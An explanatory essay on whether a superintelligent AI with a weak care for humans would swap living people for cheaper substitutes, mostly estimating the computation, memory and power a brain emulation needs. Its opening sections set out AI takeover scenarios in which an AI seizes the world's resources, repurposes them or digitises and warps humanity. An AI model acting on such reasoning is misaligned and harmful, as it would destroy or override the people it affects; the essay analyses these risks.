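# The Cost of Running a Simulated or Miniature Human Compared with Keeping a Living One

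## Why the cost of a substitute human matters

About eight billion people are alive today, and keeping them alive takes food, land, energy and a habitable planet. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have asked what would happen to those people if an AI system far more capable than any human gained control of most of the world's resources. In one scenario, the system mostly wants other things but also cares slightly that humans flourish. It might leave the eight billion alone or look after them. It might instead produce something that needs fewer resources and that it counts as a flourishing human, such as a computer model of a brain, a program that talks like a contented person, or a person bred to be much smaller. Its choice would depend partly on the resources each option requires.

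### The cheapest-satisfier argument

The worry that the AI would choose a substitute rests on five steps.

1. A very capable AI has a weak preference that humans flourish, alongside stronger preferences for other things.
2. Some arrangement of the world other than keeping the people now alive would also fulfil that preference, by the AI's own standard of what counts as a flourishing human.
3. Whatever the AI spends on this preference it cannot spend on the others, so it looks for the cheapest satisfier, meaning the least costly arrangement that still counts.
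4. A substitute costs much less to keep than a living person does.
5. The AI therefore keeps substitutes, and puts the resources that living people use to other purposes.

Step 4, the one at issue here, concerns farming, physics and computer hardware, for which figures are available. The first three steps concern what an AI would want and how it would plan, which nobody can measure in a system that does not exist. The quantity to estimate is the cost gap, which is the upkeep of a living person divided by the upkeep of a substitute. If a person takes 100 units of energy a year and a substitute takes 1, the gap is 100. The argument fails for any substitute with a gap of 1 or less, even if all the other steps are granted. A large gap would not prove the conclusion, because the other steps would still need defending.

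Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) present much of this reasoning in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue against the hope that an AI would keep people around because people serve some other value it holds. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, thought that an AI that valued simplicity would come to love humans because they are good at simplifying. The company xAI has proposed an AI devoted to truth and curiosity, for the similar reason that humans produce truths and are interesting.

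Yudkowsky and Soares use symmetry as their example because the word has fewer pleasant associations than truth or beauty. An AI that loved symmetry could rearrange a human's atoms into something more symmetrical, even though humans have symmetrical bodies and make many symmetrical objects, such as car wheels. Even if the AI had a strange notion of symmetry that ranked humans very highly, the people now alive would not be the best humans available. The AI could clone the most symmetrical living person or engineer an improved version, and it could fit in more of them by storing them compactly and with few resources.

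They compare this with chicken farming. Hens are still the most efficient way to make eggs, so farms that mainly wanted eggs kept hens in miserable conditions because that was cheapest. Farmers also bred hens that lay faster and meat chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk. Beef production may go further, since several start-ups are trying to make beef without cows, which need a lot of land.

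Farming is good evidence for step 3, and for the general claim that a creature kept for its product gets reshaped to lower the cost of the product. It is weaker evidence for step 2, because a farmer who wants eggs has no reason to care how the hen lives, while an AI that wants humans to flourish would fail at its goal by keeping them in cages. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens directly, and they accept that an AI that cared directly about human welfare would be a different case.

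*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), another page of the supplement, takes up that case. It supposes that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want", and gives two reasons to doubt that this would go well. The first is that preferences interfere with each other. A human conservationist with enough power might remove agonising parasites from nature, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. The second is that the phrase has many readings, most of which people would not like.

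Seven scenarios describe how an AI might treat humanity. It might grant any wish within a budget of energy and matter, with no safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might separate people so that they could not kill each other, but let all except the most careful ruin themselves with their wishes. It might build a small habitable world and satisfy people's spite and vengeance there as well as their love. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let people change while steering the change to its own taste. It might decide that nearly all life forms count equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might decide that it could not spare much matter, digitise everyone's brain and leave the digital people alone in a simulated environment, where the first to master the environment would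 rule the rest until the stars died out.

Yudkowsky and Soares present these as examples, not predictions. Only the digitised brains come about because the AI is economising. Cost might play some part with the nematodes, which cost almost nothing to keep. In the other five, the problem is how the AI interprets its preference, and it would remain even if living people were the cheapest option. A small cost gap would therefore remove one of the listed dangers but leave most of the others.

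### Care for people who already exist

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, rejected step 2 in an online exchange with Soares in 2023. He agreed that an AI takeover would be very dangerous, and put the chance of its killing billions of people at about 50 percent. But he disputed that a small amount of care amounts to a taste for human-like things. If people only liked the look of cows, for example, some carefully designed cow-shaped object could please them more than a cow does. Christiano thought that people also care, a little, that the cows in the field get what the cows want. He called this kindness, and defined it as concern for the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. He thought humanity as a whole spends well over a millionth of its resources on it.

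A replacement does not satisfy this kind of preference, however few resources it uses. The people it concerns already exist, and an AI that wanted to help them could ask them. Christiano argued that if they hated the proposed help, a helper with ordinary kindness would try something else, and that it would not need a full theory of human values to learn that they did not want to be killed.

It is harder to say whether an AI would have this sort of preference. Christiano pointed out that humans, the only available example of an intelligent species, do have some of it. He also noted that developers train AI systems to imitate humans and to appear kind, and that a mind with many messy preferences has many chances of including a kind one. He knew that one example is weak evidence, but he thought the opposing arguments were weaker.

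Soares granted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on the wishes of existing people in exactly the right way, those people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that an AI's preferences were likely to take that form, and he doubted that humans have the trait in Christiano's pure form. He said he might take the chance to satisfy all the fish in the world for five dollars, but not if the same five dollars could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI can likewise pass over a preference that takes almost no resources to satisfy if it likes a similar option better. Oliver Habryka, who joined the exchange, expected an AI's concern to settle on an idealised human that suited the AI, and speculated that for a language model this might be a mind better than ours at producing internet text. Soares came to give somewhat more weight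 to the possibility that an AI keeps existing people and warps them, which he put at a likelihood of at least 1 in 1,000.

Christiano's objection is strong against a substitute with no connection to anyone alive, but weaker against an upload, an emulation made by scanning a particular person's brain. An AI that cared about existing individuals might believe that they survive the scan, and some of them would agree, although Soares remarked that most people he meets do not think an upload would be them. Christiano's own position also depends on how much of its resources an AI would spend on kindness. He saw an important possibility that an AI willing to spend a trillionth would store people's brain states and run them later, but at a billionth he did not think the humans had to die at all. Ryan Greenblatt's estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* fall in the same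 range. He puts preserving the Earth at less than a billionth of resources and keeping people only as uploads at perhaps a trillionth.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argued against relying on an AI to give up even the larger of those shares just because it is so small. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 × 10^-10 of its income by leaving a gap for the Earth. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion, which Arnault would not give. Vladimir Nesov, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, is more hopeful about survival, and thinks that even a slight endorsement of human welfare could leave people with good lives on what an AI would regard as meagre resources. The two differ mainly over whether the AI would have any motive to provide those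 resources. The cost gap is between the living person and the substitute, and it could be a thousandfold even if both used only a tiny fraction of a star's output.

### Terms and units

Substitutes that run on computers fall into two groups, simulations and emulations, which differ greatly in cost. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) takes this distinction from computer science. Suppose a system has state x(t), input I and output g(x(t)), and its state changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if its internal rule is also f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track the original exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that an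 emulation behave as the original might have under the same noise.

An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal workings. For example, it might simulate the firing of one woman's neurons, connected as they are in her brain. A simulated character is a program that behaves like a person without reproducing the workings of a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

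An emulation's level of detail is the finest biological process it represents. One model might treat each neuron as a single point that fires or stays silent, a more detailed one might divide the neuron into several compartments, and another might represent molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that the detail required depends on the criterion of success. An emulator of an old computer can ignore most of what the machine did if it only has to reproduce the result of a sum, but it may have to model the electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect. In the cheapest-satisfier argument, the criterion is the AI's. Something like the diary model may be enough if the AI cares only about what a human says and does, but if it cares about what happens inside the neurons, the cost rises with each level of detail.

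Computing speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Zanichelli and colleagues put a mouse brain at around 10^14 FLOP/s. Their estimates for one mouse neuron run from 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s, slightly more than a tenfold range.

A watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Upkeep is the continuing cost of keeping a person or an emulation going, such as the electricity an emulation uses. It excludes the one-time cost of creating them, such as the scan that produces an emulation. The accounting boundary determines what counts as a person's upkeep. A boundary around the brain gives about 20 watts, one around the whole body gives about 100, and a wider one includes the farms that grow the person's food.

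With today's machines, the cost gap can easily fall below 1. NIST, the US standards agency, equates the brain's work with 10^18 operations per second. The Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee reaches that speed using 20 megawatts, a million times the brain's power. Other estimates of the brain's computation differ widely, and newer machines are more energy-efficient than Frontier. But if an emulation needed 10^18 operations per second and ran on Frontier, the cost gap would be one in a million counting only the brain's power, or five in a million counting the whole body's. In that case, an AI choosing between the two on energy alone would keep the living person.

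## How much computation a brain emulation needs at each level of detail

NIST's figure is 10^18 operations per second, but other estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s. The cost gap shrinks tenfold each time the estimate grows tenfold. The estimates differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about what a model of a brain has to contain.

### How to build an estimate

Most estimates multiply three numbers:

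FLOP/s = components × updates per second × operations per update

A spiking neural network is a simple case. Each neuron receives signals from other neurons through junctions called synapses. Each signal pushes the neuron's voltage up or down, and if the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a brief pulse, or spike, to the thousands of neurons it connects to. The leaky integrate-and-fire model has only one variable per neuron, its voltage. The program adds each incoming signal to the voltage, lets the voltage drain back towards its resting value between signals, and resets it after a spike.

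The human brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Suppose the program updates each neuron and synapse once per millisecond. An integrate-and-fire neuron takes about 5 to 13 operations per update, so all the neurons take about 10^15 FLOP/s. The synapses take far more because there are so many of them. At 10 operations per update, 10^14 synapses need 10^14 × 1,000 × 10 = 10^18 FLOP/s, and 10^15 synapses need 10^19.

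Nearly all of that work is unnecessary, because in this model a synapse only has to be updated when a spike arrives, and spikes are rare. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, settled on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, based mostly on energy use. According to one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At his rates, between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. If the program does one addition for each of them, the synapses need at most 10^15 FLOP/s, and the whole network needs roughly the same.

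The same network can therefore take 10^19 FLOP/s or 10^15, depending on whether the program visits idle synapses and how many operations it uses on each visit. Zanichelli and colleagues call skipping idle synapses event-driven simulation, and expect it to save a few orders of magnitude. The saving is smaller in dense, highly active networks, where tracking the events adds more overhead, and it is harder to achieve with neuron models whose state changes continuously. An AI looking for the satisfier that needs the fewest resources would still have good reason to write the more efficient program.

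### What each level adds

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished eleven levels of detail, adapting a list that John Fiala had presented at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. The two coarsest levels leave out neurons. One represents the mind as a set of information-processing modules, and the other represents the brain as about 100,000 connected regions. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no FLOP/s estimate for either. The next level models the average activity of 10^8 groups of neurons with 10^13 connections between them. At one operation per connection and 100 updates per second, it needs 10^15 FLOP/s.

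The spiking network level adds individual neurons, their firing and the changing states of their synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it requires 10^18 FLOP/s. However, Carlsmith noticed that their inputs multiply to 10^19: 10^15 connections, 10 operations per connection per step, and 1,000 steps per second.

At the next level, electrophysiology, the model represents what produces the voltage: the channels that let charged atoms through the cell membrane, the concentrations of those atoms and the currents they carry. It also divides each neuron into compartments, so that different branches of the cell can have different voltages. This takes 10^22 FLOP/s, ten thousand times the figure for the spiking network. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 compartments, the same as the number of connections they assumed for the spiking network. But the equations for ion channels are longer, so each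 compartment takes 1,000 operations per time step instead of 10, and the time step is ten times shorter. Those two changes multiply the computation by 1,000, and the other factor of ten comes from the slip in the spiking figure.

The metabolome level adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules that cells make and use. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^16 compartments with 100 substances in each, or 10^18 quantities. The time step and the operations per quantity stay the same, so the requirement rises a thousandfold, to 10^25 FLOP/s, only because there are more quantities to track.

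Below that level, the requirements soon become enormous. Adding proteins brings the figure to 10^26 FLOP/s, the different states of protein complexes bring it to 10^27, and their locations inside the cell bring it to 10^30. A model of every molecule would need 10^43 FLOP/s, because it would have to move 10^25 molecules 10^15 times a second. Programs that simulate individual atoms usually cover a few billionths of a second or less, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for long enough to see it work. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no figure for a model that included quantum interactions.

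Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants at a workshop on brain emulation. Most thought an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between a spiking network and the metabolome, and the commonly quoted figures of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 come from this range. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might need some elements from the protein-complex levels, but that once engineers understood the basics, most of a mature emulation could run as a spiking network or at the electrophysiology level. The poll is weak evidence of how much detail an emulation needs, and Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended.

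Sandberg and Bostrom wanted to know when people could first build an emulation, and the first one may include a lot of detail that nobody yet knows how to remove. An AI that meant to keep billions of emulations for a very long time could justify the work of finding out which parts were unnecessary. The computation a mature emulation needs is therefore the better guide for comparing that AI's emulations with living humans, and it is probably lower than what the first emulation needs.

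These estimates assume that the brain has some level below which the details stop mattering, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers have this property, so a programmer can predict what a computer will do from its logic operations without tracking the currents in its circuits. A model of turbulent water, however, has to include the small eddies to get the large ones right. Nobody has shown which case the brain resembles. In one experiment that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decision, so small events can sometimes have large effects. But brains are also noisy, and a person whose behaviour depended on the position of every molecule would behave very erratically.

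### How finely to divide a neuron

Computing requirements can vary widely within a single level of detail, and electrophysiology is the clearest example. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate uses 10^15 compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues calculated requirements for two much simpler designs. One uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The other uses neurons with five compartments each, equations for their ion channels, and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use.

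Five compartments for each of 86 billion neurons makes about 4 × 10^11 compartments. With Sandberg and Bostrom's operations and time steps, that comes to 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, less than 1/2,000 of their figure for the same level. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give a similar total for a human-scale simulation, about 10^19 FLOP/s. The website's figure for a mouse is 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 50 to 100 times the report's figure of 10^14. Switching from updating every synapse at every step to event-driven synapses would produce a difference of about that size.

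It is not yet known how many compartments a neuron needs. Researchers think two to five are often enough to capture how a neuron's branches interact with its cell body, while very detailed models could need hundreds. By the same arithmetic, an emulation with 500 compartments per neuron would need about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

Both designs leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of neurons, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. They also leave out the long-term changes in synapses that underlie learning, so an emulation built this way could not form new memories. An AI might accept that limitation, but it is doubtful that a person who could never remember the previous day would be flourishing. The 10^19 figure doesn't include the computation needed to add long-term memory.

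### Matching the brain's performance

Open Philanthropy wanted to know when AI systems might do what people do, so Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week. He defined a task as a relation between inputs and outputs. His estimate does not address whether a system that performs all these tasks would be conscious or would be the same person as any particular human.

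It also doesn't give a minimum. Carlsmith compared the exercise to studying an old bridge to find out whether you have enough bricks for a new one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 is enough, but a better engineer might use fewer.

Carlsmith used four methods. The one he trusted most, the mechanistic method, adds up the computation for signals between neurons, for learning and for other kinds of signalling. It assumes that a process inside a cell affects what a person can do only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model can summarise or omit the rest. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. With 10^13 to 10^15 such events per second, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The allowance of 100 operations leaves room for complications, such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds.

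An emulation must also compute whether each neuron fires, and the computation required depends on the neuron model. Integrate-and-fire models need about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for ion channels, needs about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 for the brain. Carlsmith found it plausible that signalling and learning together need between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, and that nothing else in the brain adds a comparable amount.

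The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs 10^9 calculations per second to do the work of the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the brain. Carlsmith gave such estimates less weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and some recent models of retinal cells need much more computation.

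Carlsmith based his upper bound on the Landauer limit, under which erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. At 20 watts, the brain can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Sandberg's version of this calculation gave a higher figure, about 2 × 10^22 operations. Carlsmith did not consider the argument conclusive, but he doubted that matching the brain would take more FLOP/s than this limit allows. His last method, which he treated only briefly, infers computation from how fast the brain moves information.

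He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is a less than 10 percent chance the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He trained as a philosopher and consulted more than 30 experts, who were not a representative sample and did not agree.

The most serious challenge to the low figure comes from work on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its input. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer artificial network that predicted very well, to the millisecond, when a detailed model of one cortical neuron would fire. Carlsmith found that networks of this sort take between 10^7 and 10^10 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. Ujfalussy and colleagues needed much less computation. They predicted the voltage of another detailed neuron model with over 90 percent accuracy by adding up its inputs and applying a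 single nonlinear step. So the seven-layer network shows that a large amount of computation is enough to imitate a cortical neuron, but a small amount might also be enough. Both groups were predicting the behavior of computer models of neurons, which could themselves be wrong.

Carlsmith noticed that some experts started with simple models that had enjoyed some success, and asked for a reason to add anything. Others started with the full complexity of the cell and wanted proof that a modeller could safely remove part of it. Because the evidence is so inconclusive, each expert tended to stay near their starting point.

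Researchers still use his figure as a unit of measurement. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10^15 FLOP/s as its human benchmark to estimate how many digital minds there could be. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a unit for comparison, with a warning that a computer of that speed would not necessarily reproduce a human mind. Including the activity of dendrites, and then the slower effects of neuromodulators and glia, would raise the figure by orders of magnitude.

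### Why copying costs more than matching

Sandberg and Bostrom's three main estimates are a thousand, ten million and ten billion times Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. For the spiking network, most of the difference comes from how they count operations. Sandberg and Bostrom update every synapse a thousand times a second, while Carlsmith counts only the spikes, so their estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand even if they agreed completely about the brain.

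The disagreement is real at the finer levels. A model that copies the brain's workings has to track every concentration and current, while Carlsmith's model can leave out those that never change what the neuron sends out. The copy must also calculate processes that happen in a brain without any arithmetic, such as where molecules go at every step as they diffuse across a cell. This is how the metabolome figure of 10^25 operations per second can be more than a thousand times larger than the number of bits the brain could erase per second on 20 watts. The figure counts the operations a computer would need to reproduce the brain's chemistry by calculation, which the brain itself doesn't perform.

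For an AI that cares only about behaviour, 10^15 FLOP/s may be more than enough, but one that cares about the internal workings would need at least enough computation for a spiking network, and perhaps much more. Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish an emulation of a typical human, with the full range of human behaviour and learning, from an emulation of one individual, with most of that person's memories and skills. Fiala thought that capturing an individual takes at least a spiking network and probably detail at the metabolome level or below, while other participants thought it takes at least electrophysiology. An AI that cared about people who already exist would therefore probably need more computation than one that was content with any human.

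An emulated brain may also need a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a complete body would take about 10^14 FLOP/s, and that surroundings convincing to all the senses would take several times that, mostly for vision. Together these are negligible for an emulation that needs 10^18 FLOP/s, but a large part of the total computation for one that needs 10^15. An AI could reduce that share by letting many people use the same simulated landscape or by simulating it in less detail.

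### Memory and communication

A computer that runs an emulation also has to store it and move signals within it. For a spiking network, Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8 bytes per connection, or 8 × 10^15 bytes (8 petabytes). Electrophysiology needs only slightly more storage, 10 petabytes, although it takes ten thousand times as much calculation. The metabolome level needs 10^18 bytes (1,000 petabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 1 to 3 petabytes for their human-scale simulation.

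With an economical spiking model, memory can easily make up most of the machine. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that one Blackwell Ultra, a recent AI chip, calculates fast enough for their mouse brain emulation but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, while the emulation needs 1 to 2 terabytes. Storing 1 to 3 petabytes would take between 3,500 and 10,400 of these chips. Ten of the much older V100 chips that Carlsmith uses for comparison could supply 10^15 FLOP/s, so a price based on FLOP/s alone would leave out nearly all of the hardware.

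Running the emulation more slowly doesn't reduce the computation needed per year of experience. At a tenth of normal speed, it needs a tenth of the FLOP/s but takes ten years to simulate one. It still needs just as much memory, so each year of experience occupies that memory for ten times as long.

Software can reduce the memory needed by doing more calculation. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that has run a network of 86 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses on a Chinese supercomputer, and that can regenerate synapses when it needs them instead of storing them. This is possible because the program builds the connections by rule, from brain scans far too coarse to show a single synapse. An upload could not use this method in the same way, because what a particular person has learned lies largely in the strengths of their individual synapses, which no short rule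 would reproduce. A newly made, generic human might start from a rule, but would need storage as soon as they began to learn.

Communication is difficult because each spike is a tiny message with thousands of destinations across the machine. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, the average message was 357 bytes long, while network links generally reach full speed only with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. An average message sent by itself would use about 4.4 percent of a link's capacity. Their program bundles messages going the same way. Because a real spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, the program can also send messages early, when the network has room.

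General-purpose computers are becoming less suited to brain simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. El Capitan, a US supercomputer, calculates about 42,400 times faster than Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times the memory. The team concludes that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does.

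*Brain performance in FLOPS*, by the research group AI Impacts, estimates the brain's communication speed in traversed edges per second, a measure of how quickly a computer can follow the links in a large network. The estimate is between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second. The eight supercomputers AI Impacts examined had similar ratios of communication to calculation, and a machine of that type with the brain's communication speed would have between about 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This range is sometimes quoted as the brain's computing power, but AI Impacts had not investigated whether the brain has the same ratio as a supercomputer. The range is more useful as a guide to what a buyer would have to pay for. If an emulation needed only 10^15 FLOP/s but all of the brain's communication speed, a conventional supercomputer able to run it would have 9 to 340 times as much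 computing speed as the emulation used.

An AI doesn't have to run on a conventional supercomputer. Neuromorphic chips are built for event-driven work, and Intel's Hala Point system has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses, about 1 percent of the brain's neurons and at most about a thousandth of its synapses. The bottlenecks are a good guide to what an emulation would cost on today's machines, but a weaker guide to what it would cost on a machine designed for the purpose.

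### Finding out which details a model can drop

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. Experiments could settle this, but faster computers will not. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested building a reference model in the finest possible detail, then removing detail until its behaviour goes wrong. A simplified model passes if its errors are smaller than the differences between repeated trials in the same brain.

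Such a test has to specify what the model should get right, and that choice affects how much computation the emulation needs. In ZAPBench, a benchmark based on zebrafish larvae, a model receives 10 seconds of recorded brain activity and has to predict the next 30 seconds in more than 70,000 neurons. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues have instead proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if it behaves like the real one, for example by finding its way around new places and responding to threats. A model could pass Zador's test even if its internal activity were all wrong, so an AI that used such a test could probably discard much more detail.

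Researchers do not yet have the recordings to do this properly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith could find no simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and the simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues described in 2025 reproduce only some basic behaviours. Computing power can hardly be the obstacle with so few neurons. According to the summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, could arrive within a decade. These would give the first good evidence about which details matter, but researchers would still have to show that the answer for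 a fly also holds for a human.

The table gives the requirements for emulating one human brain in real time, without a body or surroundings. Memory entries are blank where the sources give no figure.

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (bytes) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance only | Whatever is enough to match the brain's outputs | 10^13 to 10^17, central figure 10^15 | – | Carlsmith |
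| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Spiking network, event-driven | Neurons every millisecond, synapses only when a spike arrives | about 10^15 | 8 × 10^14 to 8 × 10^15 | Worked example, with inputs from Carlsmith and 8 bytes per synapse from Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Spiking network, every synapse at every step | The same network | 10^18 (10^19 from the stated inputs) | 8 × 10^15 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
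| Simplified human-scale simulation | Neurons with one to five compartments, no long-term learning | about 10^19 | 1 to 3 × 10^15 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels and currents in about 10,000 compartments per neuron | 10^22 | 10^16 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Metabolome | Also neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Proteome | Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^19 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
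| Protein complexes | Also their states, then their locations | 10^27 to 10^30 | 10^20 to 10^21 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Single molecules | Position and velocity of every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^26 | Sandberg and Bostrom |

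## From operations to watts

The electricity that an emulation uses depends on how many operations it needs per second and how many the machine performs with each joule of energy:

watts = operations per second ÷ operations per joule

The best AI hardware of 2026 performs roughly 10^12 operations per joule, counting the power for cooling and other supporting equipment. At that efficiency, a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the brain, uses about 1,000 watts, as much as a small electric heater.

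### Efficiency in 2026

Rubin is NVIDIA's newest AI chip. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 of them and perform up to 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 binary digits. That is up to 1.6 × 10^12 operations per joule.

The specification probably allows too little for overhead. It leaves 2,500 watts for each chip and everything that supports it, but Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, put the chip alone at 1,800 to 2,300 watts. For NVIDIA's previous generation, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated that the other parts of each server multiply the power by 1.53, the equipment that connects the servers by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by 1.4. A whole facility therefore draws 2.44 times as much power as its main chips. At the same ratio, a site needs 4,400 to 5,600 watts per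 Rubin chip and performs 7 to 9 × 10^11 operations per joule.

An operating site gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, older NVIDIA chips that each perform about 10^15 operations per second. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site's computing hardware can draw 946 megawatts. If cooling and losses add another 40 percent to that power, the site performs about 1.1 × 10^12 operations per joule.

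These are peak rates, and real programs often leave a chip idle while data arrives. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^12 operations per joule for 2026, which is a reasonable round number because it allows for such losses in AI programs.

Efficiency also depends heavily on numerical precision. By NVIDIA's figures, the Rubin site performs 1.4 × 10^13 operations per joule in 4-bit arithmetic, but only about 5 × 10^10 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. An emulation that needs 10^18 FLOP/s would use about 70 kilowatts at 4 bits and 19 megawatts at 32 bits. Nobody knows what precision an emulation needs. Some estimates put the precision of the brain's operations near 4 bits, but a program that adds thousands of tiny voltage changes may need more, because coarse rounding would turn them into zeros.

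### What one emulation would draw

At 10^12 operations per joule, a spiking network that updates every synapse at every step needs 1 megawatt. A model of electrophysiology, including ion channels and currents, needs 10 gigawatts. A model at the metabolome level needs 10 terawatts for one person, half of humanity's average power use in 2024. A model of every molecule would need 10^31 watts, the output of about 26,000 Suns.

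The largest operating AI data centre in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that its computing hardware can draw 1,037 megawatts, or about 1,240 with cooling. That is enough power to run 1.2 million emulations at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or 1,200 at 10^18. It could run one emulation at the electrophysiology level at an eighth of normal speed. Epoch AI also estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. That much power could run three electrophysiology-level emulations in real time.

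A single site may soon have the capacity of about 10 million H100s needed to run an electrophysiology emulation in real time. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a pace that would reach 10 million around the middle of 2028. Known plans are slower than that pace. Meta's Hyperion site should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

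In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss used a calculation of this kind to argue that thinking computers were far off. He estimated that matching a human mind would take over 10 terawatts, a trillion times the brain's 10 watts, and that hardware would need about 120 years to close the gap. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, replied that such a calculation can give almost any answer, depending on how many operations one assumes a brain performs. At 25 nanojoules per operation, his average for the computers then in use, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain. Hardware at the 2026 level would need 400 megawatts for the same number. Part of that 25,000-fold improvement comes from comparing an average computer with a very good one, since a good graphics chip of Sandberg's time already used only 0.04 nanojoules per operation.

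### The cost of moving data

The estimate of 1 kilowatt at 10^15 FLOP/s applies to an AI program that uses each number many times after fetching it from memory. An event-driven spiking network would do much less with each number it fetches. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the program has to look up that synapse's strength, perform a few operations and move on to another synapse stored elsewhere.

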